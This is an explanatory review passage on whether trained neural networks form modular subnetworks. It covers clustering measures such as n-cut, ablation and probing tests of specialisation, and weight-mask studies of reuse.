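# Self-modularisation in neural networks: whether trained networks split into reusable subnetworks, and why this is hard to achieve

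## What a module is and why networks were expected to form them

A neural network is modular if distinct parts of it do distinct jobs and the same part is reused wherever its job comes up. Engineers can build such parts in by hand. Self-modularisation is when ordinary training produces them without that design. In *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) trace attempts to make neural networks modular back to the last century and find that interest has grown again in recent years. Researchers still disagree about how far networks become modular by themselves, partly because they mean different things by "modular".

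### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. An input layer receives the data as numbers, one or more hidden layers transform them, and an output layer holds the answer. Each neuron holds one number, its activation, and each connection between two neurons has a weight, which sets how strongly one affects the other.

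To get a neuron's activation, the computer multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, a tutorial for newcomers, write this step as

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + b_i\Big)$$

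where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the previous layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $b_i$ is the bias. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron receives activations of 0.5 and 1 over weights of 2 and −1, with a bias of 0.25. The total is 1 − 1 + 0.25, so its activation is 0.25. Change the second weight to −3 and the total falls to −1.75, which ReLU turns into zero.

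The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A loss function combines the errors on a batch of examples into one number. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new examples, usually many thousands of times.

An ordinary loss depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks that give the same answers get the same loss, whatever their internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one found by open-ended evolutionary search and the other trained by conventional gradient descent. Their hidden neurons compute strikingly different patterns. Because the loss does not directly reward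 modules, something else must cause them if they form under gradient descent.

### What counts as a module

Here, a module is a part of a network that does an identifiable job. It may be a set of neurons, a set of weights, or a direction of activity, meaning a pattern spread over many neurons. A subnetwork is what remains of a network when all but a chosen subset of its weights are set to zero.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, define modules as subnetworks responsible for a particular function, such as one subtask of the original task. They prefer to identify these subnetworks by their weights rather than their neurons because two functions can use the same neuron without sharing any weights. Since the weights do the computing, the shared neuron may do little more than pass signals along.

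A network is structurally modular when its neurons form groups with strong or dense connections within them and weak or sparse connections between them. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, use the standard measure, Q, which compares the connections within groups with those expected from random wiring. For two equal groups, Q is 0 when the groups connect to each other as densely as they do internally, and reaches its maximum of ½ when there are no connections between them.

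Functional modularity is a matter of what the parts do, whatever the wiring looks like. Béna and Goodman start from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules and arrive at four marks of a functional module:

- It carries out one sub-function of a larger function.
- It responds only to certain kinds of input.
- Damage to it leaves the other modules working.
- It has limited access to information outside itself.

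None of these mentions wiring, and Béna and Goodman found that networks with clearly separated wiring can still do thoroughly entangled work.

No agreed definition covers all this. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an earlier version of the same work, likened modularity to beauty in art, which people all value but cannot define. Sun and Guyon attribute the difficulty to the number of properties the term covers. People expect modules to be replaceable, combinable, reusable, autonomous and specialised, but a given author typically keeps only one or two of these. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), for instance, a system may count as modular once its functional specialisation is very pronounced, whether or not its parts are reusable.

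### One adder, two adders or a tangle

A task from Csordás and colleagues illustrates the differences. A network receives four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and must output the last two digits of a+b and of c+d. Each pair has its own input neurons, and each sum has its own output neurons. At least three kinds of network could do this perfectly.

One has a single adder, so the weights that perform addition exist only once. Other weights carry a and b to the adder and its result to the right outputs, then do the same for c and d. Because the adder can handle only one pair at a time, the network must either run twice or be recurrent, meaning that it feeds its own activity back into itself over several steps.

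Another has two adders, one for each pair, that share no weights. In the third, the same weights contribute to both sums, and nobody can isolate a part that only adds.

These networks differ in three properties. Specialisation means different functions use different parts of the network. Reuse means the same part is used whenever the same function is required. Composition means the network builds an answer by passing one part's result to another. The original task hardly tests composition, because neither sum depends on the other, so the table is for a version of the task where the network must also output (a+b)+(c+d).

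| Solution | Specialisation | Reuse | Composition in (a+b)+(c+d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adder | Yes: adding and carrying data use different weights | Yes | Yes: the adder receives its own earlier results |
| Two adders | By location only: each pair has its own weights, but both sets do the same job | No | Yes, if the two adders feed a third |
| Tangle | No | No | No |

The network with separate adders composes without reusing anything. Conversely, a single adder that serves a+b and c+d and stops there is reuse without composition. Csordás and colleagues insist on this distinction, and they treat both specialisation and reuse as matters of degree. They also test specialisation on a different task, in which the network must either add or multiply the same two numbers on instruction, since a fair test needs two functions that really differ. (Typical networks, they report, specialise but do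 not reuse.)

Deleting weights does not always show which solution a network has. If the network has two separate adders, deleting one leaves the other sum intact. If it has one shared adder, deleting it makes both sums fail, but so does deleting weights from a network in which the weights for the two sums are mixed together. To distinguish a shared adder from mixed weights, an experimenter has to show that one identifiable set of weights adds whichever pair of numbers it receives.

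### What modules should make easier

Researchers want modules for practical reasons, and Salatiello (2026) argues in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* that mainstream AI research still undervalues them. Most of the benefits follow from the adder example, but they are predictions about what modules would do if a network had the right ones, and each needs testing.

A modular network should need less data, because each training example gives a shared adder two sums to learn from, while two separate adders get only one each. The shared adder should also be trained on a wider range of numbers. If a and b sometimes exceed 50 in training but c and d never do, the shared adder still learns to add large numbers and can use this to compute c+d when c and d are large.

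Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, put a version of this argument into mathematics. They consider tasks of the form

$$y(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\big(U_j^{\top}x\big)$$

Here the input $x$ consists of $m$ numbers, $U_j$ extracts a few combinations of them, and $y_j$ depends only on those combinations. In the model, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with $m$ for a non-modular network, but does not depend on $m$ for a network whose parts have the same form as the task.

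For intuition, suppose a task has ten inputs, each with ten possible values. A table covering every combination would need ten billion entries. If the answer is a sum of five functions of two inputs each, five tables of a hundred entries are enough. The theory assumes that networks are linear in their parameters, which real ones are not, and that they have separate parts from the start. Boopathy and colleagues note that separate parts are not enough in practice, and they had to devise a new learning rule to align the parts with the task. Their result is a good argument for having the right modules, but it gives no reason to think that training will find them.

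Modules should also help a network generalise systematically, which means performing correctly on new combinations of operations it has already learned. Csordás and colleagues argue that this requires reuse. For example, a network might have to compute a×b and (c+d)×e. If it uses one multiplier for both products, everything it learns from a×b also helps when one input comes from the adder. If it uses a separate multiplier for the second product, that multiplier has to learn from its own examples and may fail on numbers that were not in them. Kumar and colleagues expect this problem to be worst where training data are sparse, because a network that has learned a principle as several disconnected copies may not apply it there at all.

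A network can forget old skills when it learns a new task, because training changes whichever weights help with the new task, including weights that hold the old skills. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, reasoned that separate modules should prevent this, because learning could be switched on in one module and off in the rest. They found support for the idea in small simulated networks that evolved to tell food from poison. This protection depends on keeping skills separate, so reuse can weaken it. If a+b and c+d share an adder, and training on c+d damages it, a+b gets worse too. Reuse also spreads improvements. Kumar and colleagues point out that if calculus and physics rely on separate arithmetic, a better method learned for one doesn't help with the other.

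Last, modular networks should be easier to inspect. If a network computes two sums with one shared adder, someone only has to understand that adder, whereas two separate adders must each be checked and may fail on different inputs. If the network's functions are tangled together, there is no smaller part to study. Béna and Goodman add that separating functions makes critical points of failure easy to spot, and Sun and Guyon add that an engineer could repair or update one module without touching the others. All of this depends on the modules doing jobs that people recognise, which separation alone does not ensure.

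### Why researchers dispute the default

Modules are common outside machine learning. Ellefsen and colleagues call modularity ubiquitous in biological networks, including brains, gene regulation and protein interactions. *Atomic Units of X* (2026) cites two classic explanations. Herbert Simon argued that complex systems are more tractable and adaptable when they consist of relatively stable intermediate structures. The biologists Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued that modular organisms adapt more easily because one component can vary without simultaneous changes everywhere else.

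Brains are a limited precedent for modular networks, though. Béna and Goodman note that recent evidence has raised doubts about how modular the brain is. Brains are also under pressure to save energy, which ordinary training lacks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, cite an estimate that neural activity takes roughly 20% of the body's energy. A brain may therefore save energy by using only a few neurons for each kind of task, whereas a language model's loss function does not penalise the number of active neurons.

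Researchers still disagree about whether networks form modules through ordinary training. Csordás and colleagues observed in 2020 that people who design modules by hand implicitly assume that networks will not form them unaided, while other researchers had just found clusters of strongly connected neurons in standard networks. According to *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), gradient descent on large networks tends to miss modular solutions even when the task is modular.

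Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. In a fractured representation, one concept, such as how to add numbers, exists in several disconnected copies. In an entangled representation, things that should be independent affect each other, as when the neurons that change hair colour in an image generator also change the foliage behind. The researchers compare such representations to spaghetti code full of copied and pasted logic. *Are UFOs Real?* (November 2026) builds on their hypothesis and proposes an additional loss function to encourage more regular representations.

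Han and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion three months earlier. They found that language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning rely on largely distinct sets of neurons in six large language models, and they suggest that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. In the adder example, fracture is a failure of reuse and entanglement is a failure of specialisation. Han and colleagues measured which neurons matter for each broad kind of task, which mainly tests specialisation at a coarse scale. A model could use largely separate neurons for arithmetic and social reasoning, yet still have a dozen separate adders among its arithmetic neurons. That model would be modular by Han and colleagues' measure and fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense. Wiring measures such as Q could be high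 or low for the same model, because they do not measure what any group of neurons computes.

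## Groups of strongly connected neurons, and whether each does a distinct job

Structural modules are the simplest kind to look for, because an experimenter can search for them in a network's weights without running the network. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) searched a range of image classifiers this way in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, and found that trained networks often divide into groups better than chance would predict. Later work gives reasons to doubt that the effect is large, or that each group does a distinct job.

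### Scoring a division into groups

Filan and colleagues treat a network as a weighted graph, which is a set of points joined by links of different strengths. Each neuron is a point, and the strength of the link between two neurons in adjacent layers is the absolute value of the weight between them, so −0.5 counts the same as 0.5. The graph leaves out biases.

To score a division of the neurons into $k$ groups, they use the normalised cut, or n-cut:

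$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $X_i$. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, adds up the link strengths at every neuron in the group, so a link inside the group counts twice and a link that leaves it counts once. A low n-cut means most of each group's link strength stays inside the group. Without the volume in the formula, splitting off one weakly connected neuron would usually count as a very good division.

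For example, a network might have two input neurons and two output neurons, with links of strength 0.9 from input 1 to output 1 and from input 2 to output 2, and links of strength 0.1 from each input to the other output. The natural division pairs each input with the output it is strongly linked to. Each pair has a volume of 2 × 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2, and the links leaving it have a total strength of 0.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2.

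If input 1 instead has both 0.9 weights, it has strong links to both outputs, and input 2 has weak links to both. The four weights have the same values as before, but there is no longer a good way to divide the network. The best division puts input 2 in a group by itself. All of that group's link strength goes to the other group, so it adds 0.2/0.2 = 1 to the score. The other group adds 0.2/3.8, for a total of about 1.05.

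If we pick a group at random, and then pick one of its neurons' links with probability proportional to the link's strength, the chance that the link leads out of the group equals the n-cut divided by the number of groups. This chance is 10% in the original network and about 53% in the rearranged one.

### Finding the groups

Four neurons have so few possible divisions that a person can check them all. For a network with a thousand neurons this is hopeless, and finding the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for every large graph. Filan and colleagues use an approximate method called spectral clustering, which works as follows:

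1. Write the link strengths into a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between neurons $i$ and $j$. Write each neuron's total link strength, $d_i$, on the diagonal of a second matrix, $D$.
2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, $L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D-A)$.
3. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L_{\text{norm}}$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector $u$ assigns one number, $u_i$, to every neuron.
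4. Use a neuron's $k$ numbers as its coordinates in space, and sort the neurons into $k$ groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that gathers nearby points together.

This works because of what the eigenvalues measure. For an eigenvector $u$, the eigenvalue is

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}(u_i-u_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i u_i^2}$$

$\lambda$ is large when two strongly linked neurons have very different numbers. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues therefore give similar numbers to strongly linked neurons, and k-means puts those neurons in the same group.

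In the original four-neuron network, the smallest eigenvalue is 0. Its eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, so it can't be used to divide them. The next eigenvalue is 0.2, and its eigenvector gives 1 to input 1 and output 1, and −1 to input 2 and output 2, which divides the neurons into their natural groups.

A low n-cut has to be judged against a baseline, because any unevenness in the weights makes some divisions better than others. Filan and colleagues therefore make 50 copies of each network, randomly shuffling the weights within each layer. They cluster every copy and count how many have a lower n-cut than the original. They call the n-cut absolute clusterability, and the comparison with the shuffled copies relative clusterability.

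The four-neuron network would do badly in this comparison. There are six ways to place two weights of 0.9 among four links, and two of them give an n-cut of 0.2. A third of all shuffles would therefore match the original, so its structure could easily be due to chance. Real networks have tens of thousands of weights or more, and shuffling that many almost never produces such a neat structure.

### Trained networks against their shuffles

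In the main experiments, Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothes). They then pruned the networks, removing weights during further training until 90% were gone. They chose pruning because pressure to have fewer connections may cause modularity in biology. They divided each network into 12 groups of neurons.

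They also varied the training by using dropout, L1 regularisation or L2 regularisation. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so the network cannot rely on any single neuron. L1 regularisation adds the absolute sizes of all the weights to the loss, which pushes many weights to zero, while L2 regularisation adds their squares, which mainly discourages large weights. The table gives the results for MNIST after pruning, averaged over five networks for each method.

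| Training method | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Before training, the n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. Pruning accounts for much of the fall, since shuffled versions of the pruned networks also have n-cuts well below 10. But networks trained with dropout or without regularisation had lower n-cuts than all of their shuffled versions, even before pruning, so the arrangement of their weights matters too.

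In the L1 row, the shuffled networks divide far better than the trained ones, probably because L1 leaves so few sizeable weights that shuffling leaves small groups of neurons with almost no links to the rest. Such a group gives a very low n-cut without being a useful module, so the measure can mislead. Filan and colleagues found groups like this in some networks trained with L2 and retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero. The L2 figures exclude the discarded runs.

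The extra clusterability seems to come from learning, not from gradient descent alone. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. With only 3,000 such images, networks without dropout memorised all the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than every one of their shuffled versions, with a lower average n-cut (8.75 against 9.15). This weakens the case that each group has a meaningful job, because noise with random labels has no natural subtasks, yet memorising it produced about as much clustering as learning to recognise digits.

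Filan and colleagues also designed tasks that should favour separate groups of neurons. In their "halves" datasets, each image is two MNIST digits squeezed side by side. In one version, both digits are the same and the network only has to identify the digit. In the other, the digits are random and the network has to output the last digit of their sum. A sensible way to do the addition task would be to process each half with different neurons and combine the results at the end.

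The gap in n-cut between the trained networks and their shuffled versions was indeed larger for addition (8.46 against 9.18) than for naming (8.92 against 9.04). On the Fashion-MNIST version, the difference between the tasks nearly vanished, and the addition networks had the higher n-cut. The researchers also mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. They expected separate regions to form for the two kinds of image, making the n-cut lower than for either dataset alone, but it was between the values for the two datasets.

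The results were weaker in convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. Filan and colleagues treated each channel (the output of one filter) as a neuron. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with each of the four methods, and after pruning, none of the 40 networks beat all its shuffled versions. Before pruning, only the networks trained with L2 did so reliably. In a larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a clear effect appeared only with both dropout and pruning.

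Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much bigger set of photographs, did better. Each was more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. Filan and colleagues had only one copy of each network, though, and some of the margins were tiny. ResNet-50, for instance, had an n-cut of 4.125, against an average of 4.185 for its shuffles.

### A consistent difference can be a small one

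Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion about ordinary networks. They measure the share of a weight matrix that lies inside groups:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{1}[i\text{ and }j\text{ are in the same group}]}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the input neuron $i$ and the output neuron $j$ belong to the same group, and 0 otherwise. A $C$ of 1 means that no weight crosses between groups. With $k$ equal groups chosen at random, $C$ would be about $1/k$. Squaring the weights gives large ones more influence, so the original four-neuron network scores 0.99 even though a tenth of its link strength crosses between groups.

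$C$ was 0.6 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and divided into two groups, compared with a chance level of 0.5. Golechha and colleagues call such groups "highly enmeshed". Pythia-70m, a small language model, also scored 0.60 with two groups, but with four groups it scored 0.24, just below the chance level of 0.25.

These values depend on the search as well as on the network. A score below chance cannot be the best available, because random equal groups would do better on average, so the low scores are weak evidence that no better division exists. One possible reason the search missed better groups is that the published algorithm groups the input and output neurons separately and doesn't specify how to match the two sets of groups. The chance level also assumes equal groups. If one group held 72% of the neurons on each side and the other held 28%, random assignment would already give a $C$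 of about 0.6, so a score of 0.6 is weak evidence of a good division.

Filan's results and Golechha's are still compatible, because Filan's test ranks a trained network against its shuffles, while $C$ measures the degree of clustering. Dividing Filan's n-cuts by 12 gives the share of a typical group's link strength that leads out of the group. This share is about 74% in the pruned MNIST networks without regularisation and about 77% in their shuffles. The gap is under three percentage points, but the shuffles differ so little from each other that it is roughly ten times their standard deviation, so the trained network scores better than every shuffle. Most of its link strength still runs between groups.

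Filan's own group had seen this earlier. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 paper replaced, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Of ten fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout, only one was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs.

A network's layered structure can also produce a low n-cut. When Filan and colleagues divided their pruned networks into two groups instead of 12, the n-cut was only about 0.33, so just 17% of link strength led out of a typical group. But the shuffled networks had equally low n-cuts, and none of the 40 trained networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. This is probably because the algorithm separated early layers from late ones. Shuffling weights within a layer doesn't disturb that division,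 which doesn't show whether different neurons in the same layer do different jobs. $C$ avoids this problem because it is calculated from one weight matrix at a time.

### Testing the groups for jobs

A group of neurons could be well separated and still do nothing distinctive. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They clustered the neurons of several image networks using the weights between them, and also tried linking neurons whose activations rise and fall together. They then split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with random groups of neurons from the same layer.

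They reasoned that a group with its own necessary subtask should have two properties. It should be important, meaning that the network gets worse without it. It should also be coherent, meaning that its neurons respond to related things. To measure importance, they removed the group and recorded the fall in accuracy. This kind of test is called ablation. To measure coherence, they used two approaches:

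- They checked whether removing the group hurt some image classes much more than others.
- They used gradient descent to create an image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible. If one image can excite all the neurons, they probably detect related features. The researchers also checked whether the network assigned this image confidently to one class.

For each group, they took 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer and ranked the real group among the 20. They converted the rank to a percentile $p_i$, where a low percentile means that the group is unusually important or coherent, and combined the $n$ groups of a network into a Fisher statistic:

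$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Random groups would score 0.98 on average. A group in first place has a percentile of 0.025 and contributes 3.7, and a group in last place contributes almost nothing. The statistic therefore detects a few outstanding groups well, but it can be high even when most groups are unremarkable. If half the groups came first and the other half last, the result would be about 1.9. Hod and colleagues therefore also report an effect measure, which compares each group's score with the average of its random counterparts and equals 1 when the two match.

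The importance tests gave mixed results. Removing groups found from the weights of VGG-16, a large ImageNet network, gave a Fisher statistic of 2.54, which means it had more highly important groups than chance would produce. Its effect measure was 1.21, which means a typical group mattered about 50% more than a random one. The smaller VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 also had more highly important groups than expected, with a Fisher statistic of 1.50, but its effect measure was 0.68, so a typical group mattered about half as much as a random one.

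The groups' coherence depended on how the researchers measured it. A single image usually excited a group of strongly connected neurons more than a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a group respond to related visual features. The groups did not correspond to image classes, and removing one often affected the classes more evenly than removing random neurons. This would be expected if early and middle layers detect features that many classes share, such as edges and textures.

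The groups had the most clearly recognisable jobs in the addition version of the halves task. Hod and colleagues made pictures of what each group in the first layer responds to, and almost every group favoured one half of the image. Random groups showed this preference much less. The task has an obvious division, and the researchers knew what to look for. In general, their tests can show that a group is unusual but not what it does.

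Groups may also seem important and coherent because they contain neurons that are near-copies of each other, which a clustering algorithm will put together and a single image will excite. Hod and colleagues tried to rule this out by training CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or L2, which should contain fewer copies. Typical groups in these networks were more important than in the regularised ones, which counts against the explanation, although the Fisher statistics did not rise consistently. The comparison for coherence is hard to use because the published scores for how strongly an image excites the groups in the unregularised networks are identical to those for the falls in accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

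### Grouping neurons by what drives them or by what they affect

The weights show which neurons are connected, but two neurons may do similar work without being connected. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, therefore grouped neurons by how similarly they function. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and analysed the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy.

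Lange and colleagues defined similarity between neurons in two ways. Two neurons are similar upstream if their activations vary together across images, or if changes to the same pixels affect both. They are similar downstream if changing either one has a similar effect on the network's output, or if the effect of one on the loss depends on the activity of the other. Lange and colleagues then looked for the division into groups with the highest Q, using similarity in place of connections.

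Upstream groups had little in common with downstream groups, though the researchers had expected the definitions to give roughly the same groups. The adder task from Csordás and colleagues shows how this can happen. Two neurons might be grouped by their inputs because both respond to a and b, but separated by their effects because one affects the tens digit of the sum and the other affects the units digit. Untrained networks show the same disagreement slightly more strongly, so training does not create it.

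A group of neurons that responds to one kind of input need not be the group that produces one part of the answer, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. This makes it harder to say that a network has a particular set of modules. Hod's experiments use the images that excite a group to test what it responds to, and falls in accuracy to test what it affects, so it is less surprising that the two tests can give different results for the same groups.

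Lange and colleagues also offer an explanation for Filan's dropout result. In their networks, dropout raised Q more than L1 or L2 did, although they had predicted that it would reduce modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, but neurons within a group became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could supply the information when dropout silenced another. If the same happens in Filan's networks, dropout makes them more clusterable by adding spare copies, which has little to do with dividing a task into parts. Lange and colleagues tested only small networks on MNIST, and they note that recognising digits may not have a modular solution.

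### Separating two modules by force

The studies so far start with an ordinary network and look for groups. Béna and Goodman worked in the other direction, building the separation into the wiring and asking whether different jobs follow. Their network has two modules of 25 neurons each. Every neuron connects to every other in its own module, but only a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the modules exist. This fixes the structural modularity at

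$$Q=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

Each module receives one handwritten digit. If both digits are odd or both are even, the network must return one of them, and otherwise it must return the other. The task suits a division of labour because an efficient solution is for each module to recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

Béna and Goodman used three measures of specialisation, all of which compare how closely a module is tied to each digit:

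- **Probing.** They freeze the trained network and train a separate network to name each digit from one module's activity. A specialised module supports good guesses about one digit and poor guesses about the other.
- **Ablation.** They train a readout to name the digits from both modules together, then blank out one module. Losing a specialised module damages recognition of only one digit.
- **Correlation.** They keep one digit the same while the other varies, and check how similar the module's activity stays. If it stays similar, the module depends mainly on the fixed digit.

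They rescale each score so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, then subtract the module's score for one digit from its score for the other. Suppose a probe reads a module's own digit with 95% accuracy and the other module's digit with 60%. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.56, and the module's specialisation is 0.39. If the other module mirrors it, the whole network also scores 0.39.

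By all three measures, specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5. At Q = 0.4, about 11% of the possible connections between the modules exist, or roughly 70 in each direction. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost none of these connections were left. In the 2021 version of the experiment, which had 100 neurons per module, Béna and Goodman saw no rise in specialisation on two of their measures until Q passed 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the connections remained. A third measure, based on weight masks, began to rise substantially at a Q of around 0.4.

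These results are strong evidence that separate wiring does not guarantee separate information, but weaker evidence about which module recognises each digit. A probe can read the second digit from the first module whether that module recognised the digit itself or received the answer over the connecting links. With separate inputs, information about the second digit can reach the first module only over those links, so some of the lost specialisation may reflect extensive communication between two modules that still recognise their own digits.

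Limited resources made specialisation more likely, but which limit mattered most depended on the design. When each module saw only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules mattered most. When both modules saw both digits, their size mattered most, and they specialised once each was too small to recognise two digits on its own. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, since knowing one then usually reveals the other, and it was stronger when the modules received letters from two different sets.

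The scores also depended on how the network produced its answer. When each module had its own output and the network used the more confident one, one module often ended up producing the answers while the other supplied it with information. The module producing the answers needs information about both digits, so the measures count it as unspecialised, although Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this arrangement is arguably a division of labour too.

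Specialisation also changed while a network was processing a single example. It dropped as soon as the modules began to exchange information over many connections, and if the images were noisy, it kept falling as the exchange continued. When the digits appeared at different times, a module that had not yet received its own digit began to specialise in the other module's digit, then switched when its own arrived.

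## Specialisation and reuse: what weight masks found in ordinary networks

Clustering first groups neurons and then looks for what each group does. Csordás and colleagues instead started with an operation, such as adding two numbers, and searched a trained network for the weights that perform it. They used this method to inspect ordinary networks, not to make them modular. They found that networks partly separate different operations, but that a network needing the same operation in two places tends to learn it twice.

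An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, shows why the masks select weights rather than neurons. Its gates are neurons that control what the network stores and forgets. New input and the network's stored state both drive the same gates, but through different weights. A list of neurons would show only the shared gates and miss the two separate sets of connections into them.

### Learning which weights to keep

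The method starts with a network that has already learned the full task. The experimenter freezes its weights and picks a target task, usually a subset of the training examples, such as the additions from a mixture of additions and multiplications. Training then adjusts only a weight mask, a list of decisions to keep or remove each weight.

Gradient descent works by small changes, and a decision to keep or remove a weight has no halfway point. Fractional mask values would solve this, but multiplying weights by fractions could change what the network computes. Csordás and colleagues therefore keep the decisions binary and train the probability of each one:

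1. Give each weight $w_i$ a number $l_i$, called a logit. The probability of keeping the weight is $\sigma(l_i)=1/(1+e^{-l_i})$. Every weight starts with a probability of 0.9, which is a logit of about 2.2.
2. Draw two random numbers, $U_1$ and $U_2$, between 0 and 1, and compute a Gumbel-sigmoid sample:
$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i-\log(\log U_1/\log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$
The temperature $\tau$ is 1 in all the experiments.
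3. Round the sample to get $b_i$, which is 1 if $s_i$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Use $b_i w_i$ in place of $w_i$.
4. Run the network on the target task and compute the loss. Add the penalty $\alpha\sum_i l_i$, where $\alpha$ sets its strength.
5. Adjust the logits by gradient descent, and repeat from step 2 with new random numbers.
6. When training ends, keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5 and remove the rest.

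For example, a weight with the starting logit of 2.2 stays in 90% of draws on average. If both random numbers are 0.5, the logarithm in step 2 is zero and $s_i$ is 0.9, so the weight stays. If $U_1$ is 0.01 and $U_2$ is 0.9, $s_i$ is about 0.17, so the weight is removed.

The rounding in step 3 would normally block learning, because a small change in $s_i$ almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. The solution is a straight-through estimator:

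$$b_i=[\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5}-s_i]_{\text{stop}}+s_i$$

The network uses the rounded value, but the gradient calculation treats the part in brackets as a constant, so the gradient is that of $s_i$. This is an approximation, but its errors do not build up from layer to layer, because the path from the loss to any logit contains only one rounding step.

The penalty pushes every logit down at the same rate. A weight is kept only if it matters enough to the target task for the loss to push its logit back up. By the end of training most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so few are near the threshold in step 6.

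Csordás and colleagues then test the masked network on the target task and on other tasks. They also invert the mask, which removes the weights it had kept. If the target task fails and another task still works, the other task did not depend on those weights. Inversion is conclusive only when the tasks share no weights, since it also removes any weights both use.

### Measuring the overlap between two masks

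Two numbers describe how far the masks for two tasks overlap. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of weights that the masks keep, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{IoMin}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights that both tasks use divided by the number that at least one of them uses. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the same overlap by the number of weights used by the task that uses fewer. If one task uses 1,000 weights, all of which are among the 3,800 that another task uses, IoMin is 1 and IoU is 1,000/3,800, or about 0.26.

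Some overlap happens by chance. Two random masks have an IoU of about 0.33 if each keeps half the weights, and about 0.05 if each keeps a tenth. It is also unclear how much two tasks should share, so Csordás and colleagues rely mainly on how accuracy changes when they remove weights, and use overlap as supporting evidence.

### Different operations with the same inputs and outputs

To test specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply a pair of two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations use the same input and output neurons, and two extra inputs indicate which operation to perform. This design encourages the operations to share weights, so any separation would suggest that training tends to give them different ones. They tested an LSTM and a feedforward network, which passes data through its layers once.

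In both networks, the masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. The multiplication mask contained 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, so the IoU of the two masks could not have exceeded 0.26, even if every weight used for addition was also used for multiplication.

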